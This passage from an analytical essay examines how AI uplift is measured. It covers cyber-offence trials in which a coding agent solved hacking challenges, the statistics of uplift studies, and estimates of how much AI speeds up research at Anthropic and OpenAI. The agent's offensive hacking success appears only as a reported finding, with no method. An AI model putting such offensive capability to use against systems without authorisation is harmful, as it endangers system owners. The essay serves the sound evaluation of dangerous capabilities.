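RAND's results were soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues returned to the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, using the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

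This follow-up isn't an uplift trial, because it had no participants or control group. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it with novices. Even so, a trial that found almost no uplift on the harder challenges was badly out of date within months of finishing. The deployment changed as much as the model did, because the agent carries out steps that the 2025 participants had to do themselves on a chatbot's advice.

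An agent can still need human help against a harder target. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers sorted 40 people into pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Cybersecurity experts rated the severity of 128 security findings, which captures more than whether someone solved a puzzle. Working alone, the agent never gained a foothold on any machine inside the network. The different model and network could both explain why it did so much worse than RAND's agent.

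Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the kind of challenges they used may soon be too easy to be informative. They recommend tests in which human defenders try to detect and stop the attack, because AI may also be helping defenders. Such tests are expensive, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill and tools as well as the attacker's.

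## What productivity studies can tell us about dangerous capabilities

Trials of harmful tasks are few, and most are small. Studies of AI at work are far more numerous, and some cover thousands of people, so they are a natural place to look for evidence about misuse. That evidence seems mixed. AI slowed experienced programmers down in METR's first trial, so perhaps it wouldn't help a competent hacker either. But the weakest call-centre agents gained most from their AI tool, so perhaps the least skilled attackers would also gain most.

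Either conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The average effect describes the people who matter.
2. The task in the study represents the harmful one.
3. The control group has what an attacker would have anyway.
4. The study is large enough to detect the effect that matters.
5. The model tested is the model that attackers can get.

Trials of dangerous capabilities rely on the same premises, although their designers choose people and tasks that make those premises more plausible. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people and sorted the problems they described into nine types. Four are familiar from trials in other fields. Another four are also familiar, but the usual remedies work less well on them. The ninth, a model that changes during the study, has little or no precedent. The interviews may miss problems that arise inside AI companies, because only one interviewee worked for one.

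### The average effect describes the people who matter

An employer can usually judge an AI tool by its average effect on output. If Ines writes five more reports and Dev writes one fewer, the insurer is four reports better off. Harm doesn't cancel out like this, because an attacker who does worse with AI doesn't undo the damage done by one who does better.

Suppose 1,000 people are trying to make something dangerous, and experts score their work out of 100. Only work that scores above 80 would succeed, and without AI nobody scores above 60. With AI, 20 people go from 45 to 85, while the other 980 follow some bad advice and lose 0.8 points each.

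average change = (20 × 40 − 980 × 0.8) ÷ 1,000 = 0.016 points

The average has hardly moved, but the number of people who could cause harm has gone from zero to 20. Counting successes instead of averaging scores would reveal the change, as long as the trial included some of the 20. A random sample of 77 people from this population would include none of them about one time in five.

Researchers can learn something about who gains by comparing subgroups, as Hong and colleagues did for the cell-growing task in their laboratory trial. They detected no difference in the benefit of AI by participants' reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with AI. But such checks need about four times as many people as the main comparison, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

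The recruits also differ from attackers in ways that subgroup analysis can't fix. Paskov's interviewees pointed out that researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. A volunteer who gives up after a bad week tells us little about someone who would keep trying for a year.

A small average productivity gain at work is weak evidence that AI is harmless. A large average gain is more informative because it means at least some people gain a lot, but those people might not gain as much on a harmful task.

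### The task in the study represents the harmful one

Researchers studying customer support can count the chats that a company pays its staff to resolve, but nobody can ethically measure the equivalent for an attack. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was running a cybersecurity study, worried that its simulated networks might not resemble real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

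Ordinary work also lacks some of the hardest parts of an attack. A customer support agent doesn't have to avoid detection or buy materials without arousing suspicion. There are also usually several ways to do harm, and a trial can test only one. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want a stand-in task that matches a specific threat and that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Their own task was too easy for people with only the internet, and they expect finding one that meets both conditions to take a huge investment. They suggest adding obstacles to a realistic task, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. That should make a difference between the groups easier to see, but the difference may partly reflect how well AI handles the added obstacles.

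A better reply is to test the stand-in tasks themselves. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose scoring every task on features such as the expertise it needs, how long it takes and how easily others would detect it. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on others with similar scores. They would still have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the harmful one, because nobody can measure uplift on the harmful task. The suggested standard is also low in places. In the main text, the researchers say a stand-in should explain at least a quarter of the variation in uplift on similar tasks, but in an appendix they would accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

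Attacks, like software development, have bottlenecks, so a better written plan may bring an attacker no closer to success if another stage is still holding them up. If a newer model helps with that stage, the earlier gains all start to count at once, and a series of reassuring results could end abruptly.

### The control group has what an attacker would have anyway

In a workplace study, the natural baseline for an AI tool is the software people already use, but it is harder to say what an attacker already has. Hong's control group could search the web but couldn't use AI, post questions in forums, send email or message anyone. A real attacker can do all of those things, and may already have an older chatbot or a free downloadable model. A trial with this control group can fairly estimate what AI as a whole adds, but it tends to overstate what one new model adds.

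Developers can instead compare each new model with the last one. The danger is what one of Paskov's interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a company sets its limit at an uplift of 2.8, as Anthropic did in 2025, and each release raises people's scores by 30% over the previous one. No single release comes anywhere near the limit, but five in a row do:

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7

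A trial could include two control groups, one without AI and one with the best tools already available, but the group without AI will get harder to maintain. Many programmers already refuse to work without it, and volunteers in a control group can cheat. Paskov's interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, separate premises and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to using AI. They also said that the large rewards researchers may offer to imitate an attacker's determination give the control group a stronger reason to cheat.

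### The study is large enough

Even one support agent provides a lot of data, because each agent resolves hundreds of chats a month. A volunteer in a laboratory trial provides much less, because the only result is whether they complete the task, and most volunteers don't.

Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and AI raises that to 10%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation is:

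people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure the chance variation in the two groups' results, and the last term is the size of the rise. Because the rise is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

By the same formula, a trial the size of Hong's, with about 77 people per group, would detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% only about one time in five. AI would have to raise the rate to nearly 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. So such a trial would usually find "no significant difference" even if AI had doubled the number of people who could do the task.

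Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. To detect a gap that wide, 75 people per group would have been plenty. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. Fewer than 7% of either group actually succeeded.

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people, but a trial with two groups of 430, each person attending 39 four-hour sessions, would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. Luca Righetti, who helped run Hong's trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He thinks the main obstacle to running more of these trials is a shortage of people who can organise them rather than money, since a trial costs about as much as building a good biology benchmark.

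Researchers can also get more information from each participant by recording how far they got. In Hong's trial, this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance further. Partial progress is much more informative than the handful of full successes, but it measures something slightly different, since someone who gets halfway hasn't done any harm.

When successes are rare, no feasible trial is large enough to detect uplift. Detecting a rise from one success per 1,000 people to three would take about 7,800 people in each group. Whether a trial is large enough also depends on the smallest uplift that would matter. With a baseline success rate of 5%, 77 people per group is far too few if a doubling would be serious. If only a fivefold rise would be serious, the same trial has about a 95% chance of detecting it.

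### The model tested is the model that attackers can get

According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while Hong's trial was running. Studies of ordinary work also lag behind new models, often by more. The best evidence on Copilot comes from versions that no capable attacker would choose today.

Even if the model stayed the same, people would get better at using it. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that studies confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped the AI spot what had gone wrong.

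Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker automated tests that companies run on every model. This would leave some months of uncertainty after each release, which he thinks is tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. The consultants whose gains vanished once they lost ChatGPT provide some support for this, since their results suggest that cutting off access can remove much of the uplift. But a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

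Vaccaro and colleagues go further and propose predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. These predictions require data from many past trials, but the researchers found nine published evaluations of harmful tasks. Four gave no figure from which to calculate an uplift, and only one had public data.

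### People alone, AI alone, and both together

Most uplift trials compare people with AI to people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the AI does the task by itself, which allows two calculations:

uplift = score of people with AI ÷ score of people alone

synergy = score of people with AI ÷ the better of the two scores achieved alone

Suppose people alone score 10, the AI alone scores 50 and people with the AI score 25. The uplift is 2.5 but the synergy is only 0.5, because people with the AI score half of what it scores alone. This is close to what happened with the novices who answered molecular biology questions. A developer who saw only the uplift might judge the model fairly safe, but a user who simply trusted the AI could probably do much better, since it scores 50 alone.

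The AI-alone condition is also easy to repeat for every new model. The RAND researchers did something similar when they gave an agent the challenges from their earlier hacking trial, and the result changed their view of the risk within months. The condition works less well for laboratory tasks, because a chatbot can write instructions but can't handle a pipette.

The uplift ratio is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial the control group may have failed by bad luck. When none of ten people succeed, the true success rate without the model could still be as high as about 26%.

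### Why rollout studies can't fill the gap

One of Paskov's interviewees thinks researchers should use phased launches more, since companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once anyway. That is good advice for studying work, but a difference-in-differences study of serious harm would have very little to compare.

The outcomes are rare. Suppose a kind of attack happens twice a year worldwide on average, and a new model doubles the rate. Even without the model, about one year in seven would have four or more attacks, so one such year would prove little. The usual check for parallel trends doesn't help either, because if nearly every month before the release has zero attacks in both groups, the graph is flat whether or not the groups are comparable.

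The outcomes are also hidden because attackers conceal what they do, many plots fail without anyone noticing, and governments keep some of what they know secret. If the police look harder for AI-assisted plots after a model comes out, the number on record may rise even if the true number stays the same.

There is no clear comparison group, because companies often release a model to most of the world at once, and people in countries without access may be able to get accounts elsewhere. Researchers would also need to know when each attacker started using the model, a date that company records provide for office workers.

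Hacking is a partial exception, because attacks are common and victims report some of them. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and the teams that track hackers build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. This would make the outcomes easier to see, but the links wouldn't show whether AI had increased the activity. Hackers who are already expanding may be the first to pick up new tools, just as open-source projects that were about to get busier may have been the first to adopt coding agents.

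### How much proof to ask for

Researchers disagree about what should count as evidence of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a p-value below 0.005 for a new claim that AI caused something, a tenth of the usual 0.05. It argues that the field is young, that researchers have many choices in how they analyse the data, and that early false positives would set a bad precedent. It also asks researchers to report the exact p-value and describe the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, instead of simply significant or not.

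The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes a small trial more likely to miss a real effect. The table shows roughly how often a trial with 77 people per group would detect a real increase from a 5% success rate.

| True success rate with AI | Detected at 0.05 | Detected at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 5% |
| 15% | 55% | 24% |
| 25% | 95% | 79% |

If a company added safeguards only when a trial this size passed the stricter test, it would miss a doubling 19 times out of 20.

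Romero-Severson and colleagues reject significance tests for this purpose. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to be meaningful. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what people do. Their rule of thumb for sample size depends on how persistent the imagined attacker is. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the trial should have at least 100 people using AI, so that it might catch a success that happens 1% of the time. A group that size would have only about a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

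The case for detailed observation is strong, since it can show which safeguards would help. The case against formal tests is weaker. Anthropic and Amazon have both used trial results to decide what protections a model needed before release, which counts against the claim that nobody currently needs a simple go or no-go answer from uplift studies. Without a formal test, developers would still have to make that decision, but outsiders would find it harder to check the rule behind it.

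Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the significance threshold at 0.05 and raise the power to 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. For the doubling from 5% to 10%, this takes about 715 people per group, while a stricter threshold of 0.005 with the usual 80% power takes about 730. The extra people reduce the chance of missing a real effect under their proposal, and the chance of a false alarm under the stricter threshold.

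Equivalence tests would also stop companies from treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. An equivalence test assumes the uplift is above a stated limit unless the data rule that out. The interval for the main result in Hong's trial ran up to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, so the trial would pass with a limit of three times that rate and fail with a limit of two.

Another option is to estimate the chance that uplift exceeds the limit. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon call their method a "threshold exceedance" framework, but they don't estimate this probability. Their rule combines a minimum gain with a significance test, corrected for the number of measures tested. With ten measures, for example, the correction would require a p-value below 0.005 on at least one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected p-values too, because strict corrections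 can hide real risks.

Hong's figures come closer to an estimate of this kind. They give a combined estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85% chance that AI helped at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, those numbers imply about a 13% chance that AI more than doubled the success rate. This depends on an after-the-fact model of an average novice, but a regulator can use it without treating the question as yes or no.

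Whether 13% is too high depends on the cost of each error. A false alarm costs biologists useful answers and the company money, while a missed danger could cost lives. Adding safeguards costs less on average when:

chance that uplift exceeds the limit > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act once the chance passes about 5%, so 13% is more than enough. If a miss is only three times as bad, it should wait until the chance reaches 25%. These ratios are guesses, but using a fixed p-value cutoff also implies a ratio, which is left unstated.

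Companies can reduce the harm a false alarm does. Righetti points out that the filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, and he argues that developers should have them working before a trial shows the need. Using them early also gives developers time to reduce how many harmless questions they block. A false alarm then does less harm, so a company needs weaker evidence before switching the filters on.

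## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

When AI researchers use an AI tool, a gain in their productivity is itself the dangerous capability, because a company whose staff work faster reaches more powerful models sooner, and those models may speed the staff up again. Suppose safety researchers need two years to learn how to control models of a certain ability, and companies would normally take three years to build them. If progress doubles in speed, the models arrive after a year and a half, six months before anyone knows how to control them. AI can speed up safety research too, but it does less to speed up the work of legislators or outside testers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily, citing the dangers of faster AI progress.

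Anthropic has set a threshold for this risk in its safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026, under which Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. Overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects it to be.
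2. Anthropic can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its own models. It has no control group, because its rivals also use AI. A trial inside the company would run into the problem METR had with programmers who refused to give up AI for half their tasks.

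### Coding speed, researcher uplift and the pace of progress

A claim that AI makes research "four times faster" could refer to coding speed, researcher uplift or the pace of progress. Coding speed is how much more code a person produces in an hour. Researcher uplift covers the whole job, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of four would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast. The pace of progress is how quickly a company's models improve, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments and training.

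AI usually speeds up overall progress much less than it speeds up coding, because a researcher who finishes the code sooner still has to wait for the experiment to run. For example, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.15 times as fast.

### What eight times more code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase would imply for research if the new code were as good as the old, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding.

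researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This is the same kind of value formula METR used for the engineer with documents and pull requests. If researchers still spend half their time coding, the work they used to do in a day now takes 56% of a day, an uplift of 78% on old tasks. The work they now do in a day would have taken 4.5 days without AI, an uplift of 350% on new tasks. The gain in value is about 183%, between the two uplifts.

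The square root is exact only if researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with other values of the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
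| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes with how well extra code substitutes for other work, although the same assumption changed the answer several-fold in Cunningham's table of gains from a fivefold speed-up. Cunningham started from how fast the tool was, while Kwa starts from how much code people ended up producing. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, people stop writing it, so an eightfold rise is possible only if coding has become extremely quick, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute, a much smaller speed-up produces the same rise. The two cases happen to give nearly the same gain when the rise is close to eightfold.

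Kwa also considers the possibility that AI helps less with more important code, such as the code for a large experiment. With plausible assumptions about the mix, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

To get from researchers to overall progress, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has 0.45. If computing power stays the same:

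overall speed-up = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8

So writing eight times as much code leads to less than twice as much progress. This result depends on the exponent, which is a judgment. An exponent of 0.4 would give a speed-up of 1.5, and an exponent of two-thirds would give exactly 2, which is Anthropic's threshold. With an exponent of 0.55, reaching the threshold takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

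### Wordier and barely useful code

Kwa's main worry is that AI writes longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by 1.8 gives a 4.4-fold rise and lowers his estimate of researcher uplift to around 2. He doubts the correction should be much larger. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the baseline over the next two quarters. He sees no sign that the newer models were much wordier than earlier ones.

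Researchers also write code that they would not have bothered to write by hand, the Cadillac tasks described earlier. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. People may also spend more time on code because working with AI is fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time to get the most research done.

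Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. On those assumptions, the real increase in code would be about 2.5-fold, which Kwa's two formulas convert to a researcher uplift of 1.6 and an overall speed-up of 1.3. The overall speed-up could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8, depending on how one judges the quality of the code. Anthropic could narrow that range by checking a sample of the code.

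Other errors would make these estimates too low. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive outside coding, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its staff, the median answer was that AI had raised output fourfold. However, Redwood Research thought at the time that a true researcher uplift of four was very unlikely.

The eightfold figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so it does not separate AI's effect from that of other changes at Anthropic since 2024. New staff, better internal software or a different mix of projects could each account for some of the rise.

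### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models are improving and ask why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first such attempt by outsiders with extensive access to a company's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models.

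To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which places models and tests on a single scale so that it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. This lets researchers compare models released years apart, even though the old ones would fail most new tests and the new ones get nearly everything right on the old tests.

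METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth before it.

| How METR estimated the acceleration | Growth since October 2025 relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

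The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. The wider range across analyses better reflects how much is unknown, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the Anthropic-only figure is the better one.

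Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The newer internal models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

A test score also isn't the same as usefulness. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines progress by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge models' relative economic value, because no single benchmark could fairly compare very different models.

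### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have been about 1.2 without it.

METR had no control group for this number, so it extended Anthropic's earlier trend past October 2025 to estimate what would have happened without AI. Many things could have caused the departure from that trend, and METR considered the possible causes one by one. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, doesn't explain it. It thinks other factors probably did influence the first burst in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the speed-up still under way a year later. Going from there to 80% was a judgment by people who had seen the company's data and talked to its staff. EconoTimes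 reports that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

Readers can't check the judgment because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, although its conclusion that none would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year is public. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details it withheld might help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate because faster development is the danger here, and METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. But METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

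Trends in AI test scores have broken before for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started building reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes that faster growth. A new training technique could still have caused a similar break in October 2025, and a graph of test scores would look the same as if AI had sped up research.

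### Who gets the credit for extra experiments?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out the wrong kind of computing power. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have three times as many ideas has good reason to triple the chips it gives them. Using Greenblatt's exponents:

effect of faster researchers = 3^0.55 ≈ 1.83

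effect of more experiment chips = 3^0.45 ≈ 1.64

combined effect = 1.83 × 1.64 ≈ 3

On a log scale, the researchers account for 55% of the gain and the chips for 45%. If METR's 80% includes both, AI's part is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

The calculation assumes Anthropic could keep adding chips at the same cost. Tadepalli concedes this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and customers. If extra chips get steadily more expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI's share would be higher.

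The attribution also depends on what Anthropic would have done without AI. If it moved chips to experiments only because AI had given researchers more to test, AI caused the whole gain, because without it Anthropic would have had neither the ideas nor the extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli's own argument that AI uplift gives a company the incentive to scale up describes this case. If Anthropic was going to expand its experiments anyway, the 45% attributed to the chips is correct. The split still matters for regulators, because it suggests that limiting research chips would slow progress. It also matters for Anthropic's threshold, whose second condition treats computing power as a rival explanation to AI.

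### Does a doubling fit with the code figures?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped researchers up by far more than two. Suppose that half of past progress came from growth in training compute and half from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

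(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiment chips grows no faster than before, researchers have to be 3², or nine, times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine. Her best guess for today is higher, around ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more work. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

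Applying the same steps to Kwa's figure gives a much smaller result. With a researcher uplift of 2.83, algorithms improve 1.68 times as fast and overall progress is 1.34 times as fast. Kwa's 1.8 was higher because his formula doesn't treat training compute as a separate source of progress.

The gap between 1.34 and METR's estimate of about 2 could have several explanations. Kwa's figure covers the spring, when code output was still climbing steeply, while METR's work ran until the end of October. AI may also help a great deal with research outside coding. Some of the acceleration may instead come from extra experiments, a new technique or a benchmark that overstates recent models' abilities. Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift favour the first two explanations, but only weakly, because the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

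### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Over 2026, Anthropic's stated position has moved closer to the threshold of a sustained doubling in the pace of research attributable to AI. In April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short" of that. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less confident than before that the speedup was still below double, because its models were now getting nearly everything right on its most concrete tests.

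The private version of the August report was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, though an overall figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

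METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed this early-warning threshold with the models it had in mid-July, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A few months later, Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment and the policy's wording to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

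No method described here can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. When Claude Opus 4 came close to the limit in the bioweapons trial, Anthropic applied its stricter protections anyway. The same approach here would have meant treating the doubling as having happened by August.

METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because few people had answered, the response options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier trials had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR still agreed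 that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing three measures, including how much of the company's AI research is performed by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

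The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, which doesn't show how much more work gets done because of Claude. Suppose a team finishes 100 equal pieces of work a month and Claude leads 26 of them. If people would otherwise have done those 26 themselves, and supervising Claude takes no time, the team now finishes 100 pieces in the time that 74 used to take, an uplift of 35%. If nobody would have done them without AI, those 26 pieces may have added almost nothing. If handing them over freed the best researchers for the decisions that matter most, the uplift could be well above 35%. The 26% is consistent with all three cases, so estimating the uplift also requires an estimate of what the team would have done without Claude.

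OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at the research tasks that staff give them. It sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Success rates generally rose during 2026, though staff rarely gave agents high-level planning tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

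A success rate leaves out the time people spend on the agent. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends 40 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work. When the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

average time = 40 minutes + (share of failures × 180 minutes)

At March's 23% success rate, this comes to 179 minutes, so using the agent saves nothing. At October's 46%, it comes to 137 minutes, an uplift of 31%. But if instructing and checking took 80 minutes, even the October rate would save only three minutes. The success rate also depends on which jobs researchers give to agents. They handed over harder and longer jobs as the year went on, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Handing over only the jobs that suit an agent makes the rate look higher than it would be across all their work.

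Both companies could come closer to measuring a treatment effect by randomly choosing which research teams get a new internal model a few weeks early. The other teams would still have the previous model, so few people would refuse to take part. The trial would measure how much the new model helps a team compared with the old one, but not the pace of the whole company's progress, because teams share code, chips and discoveries.
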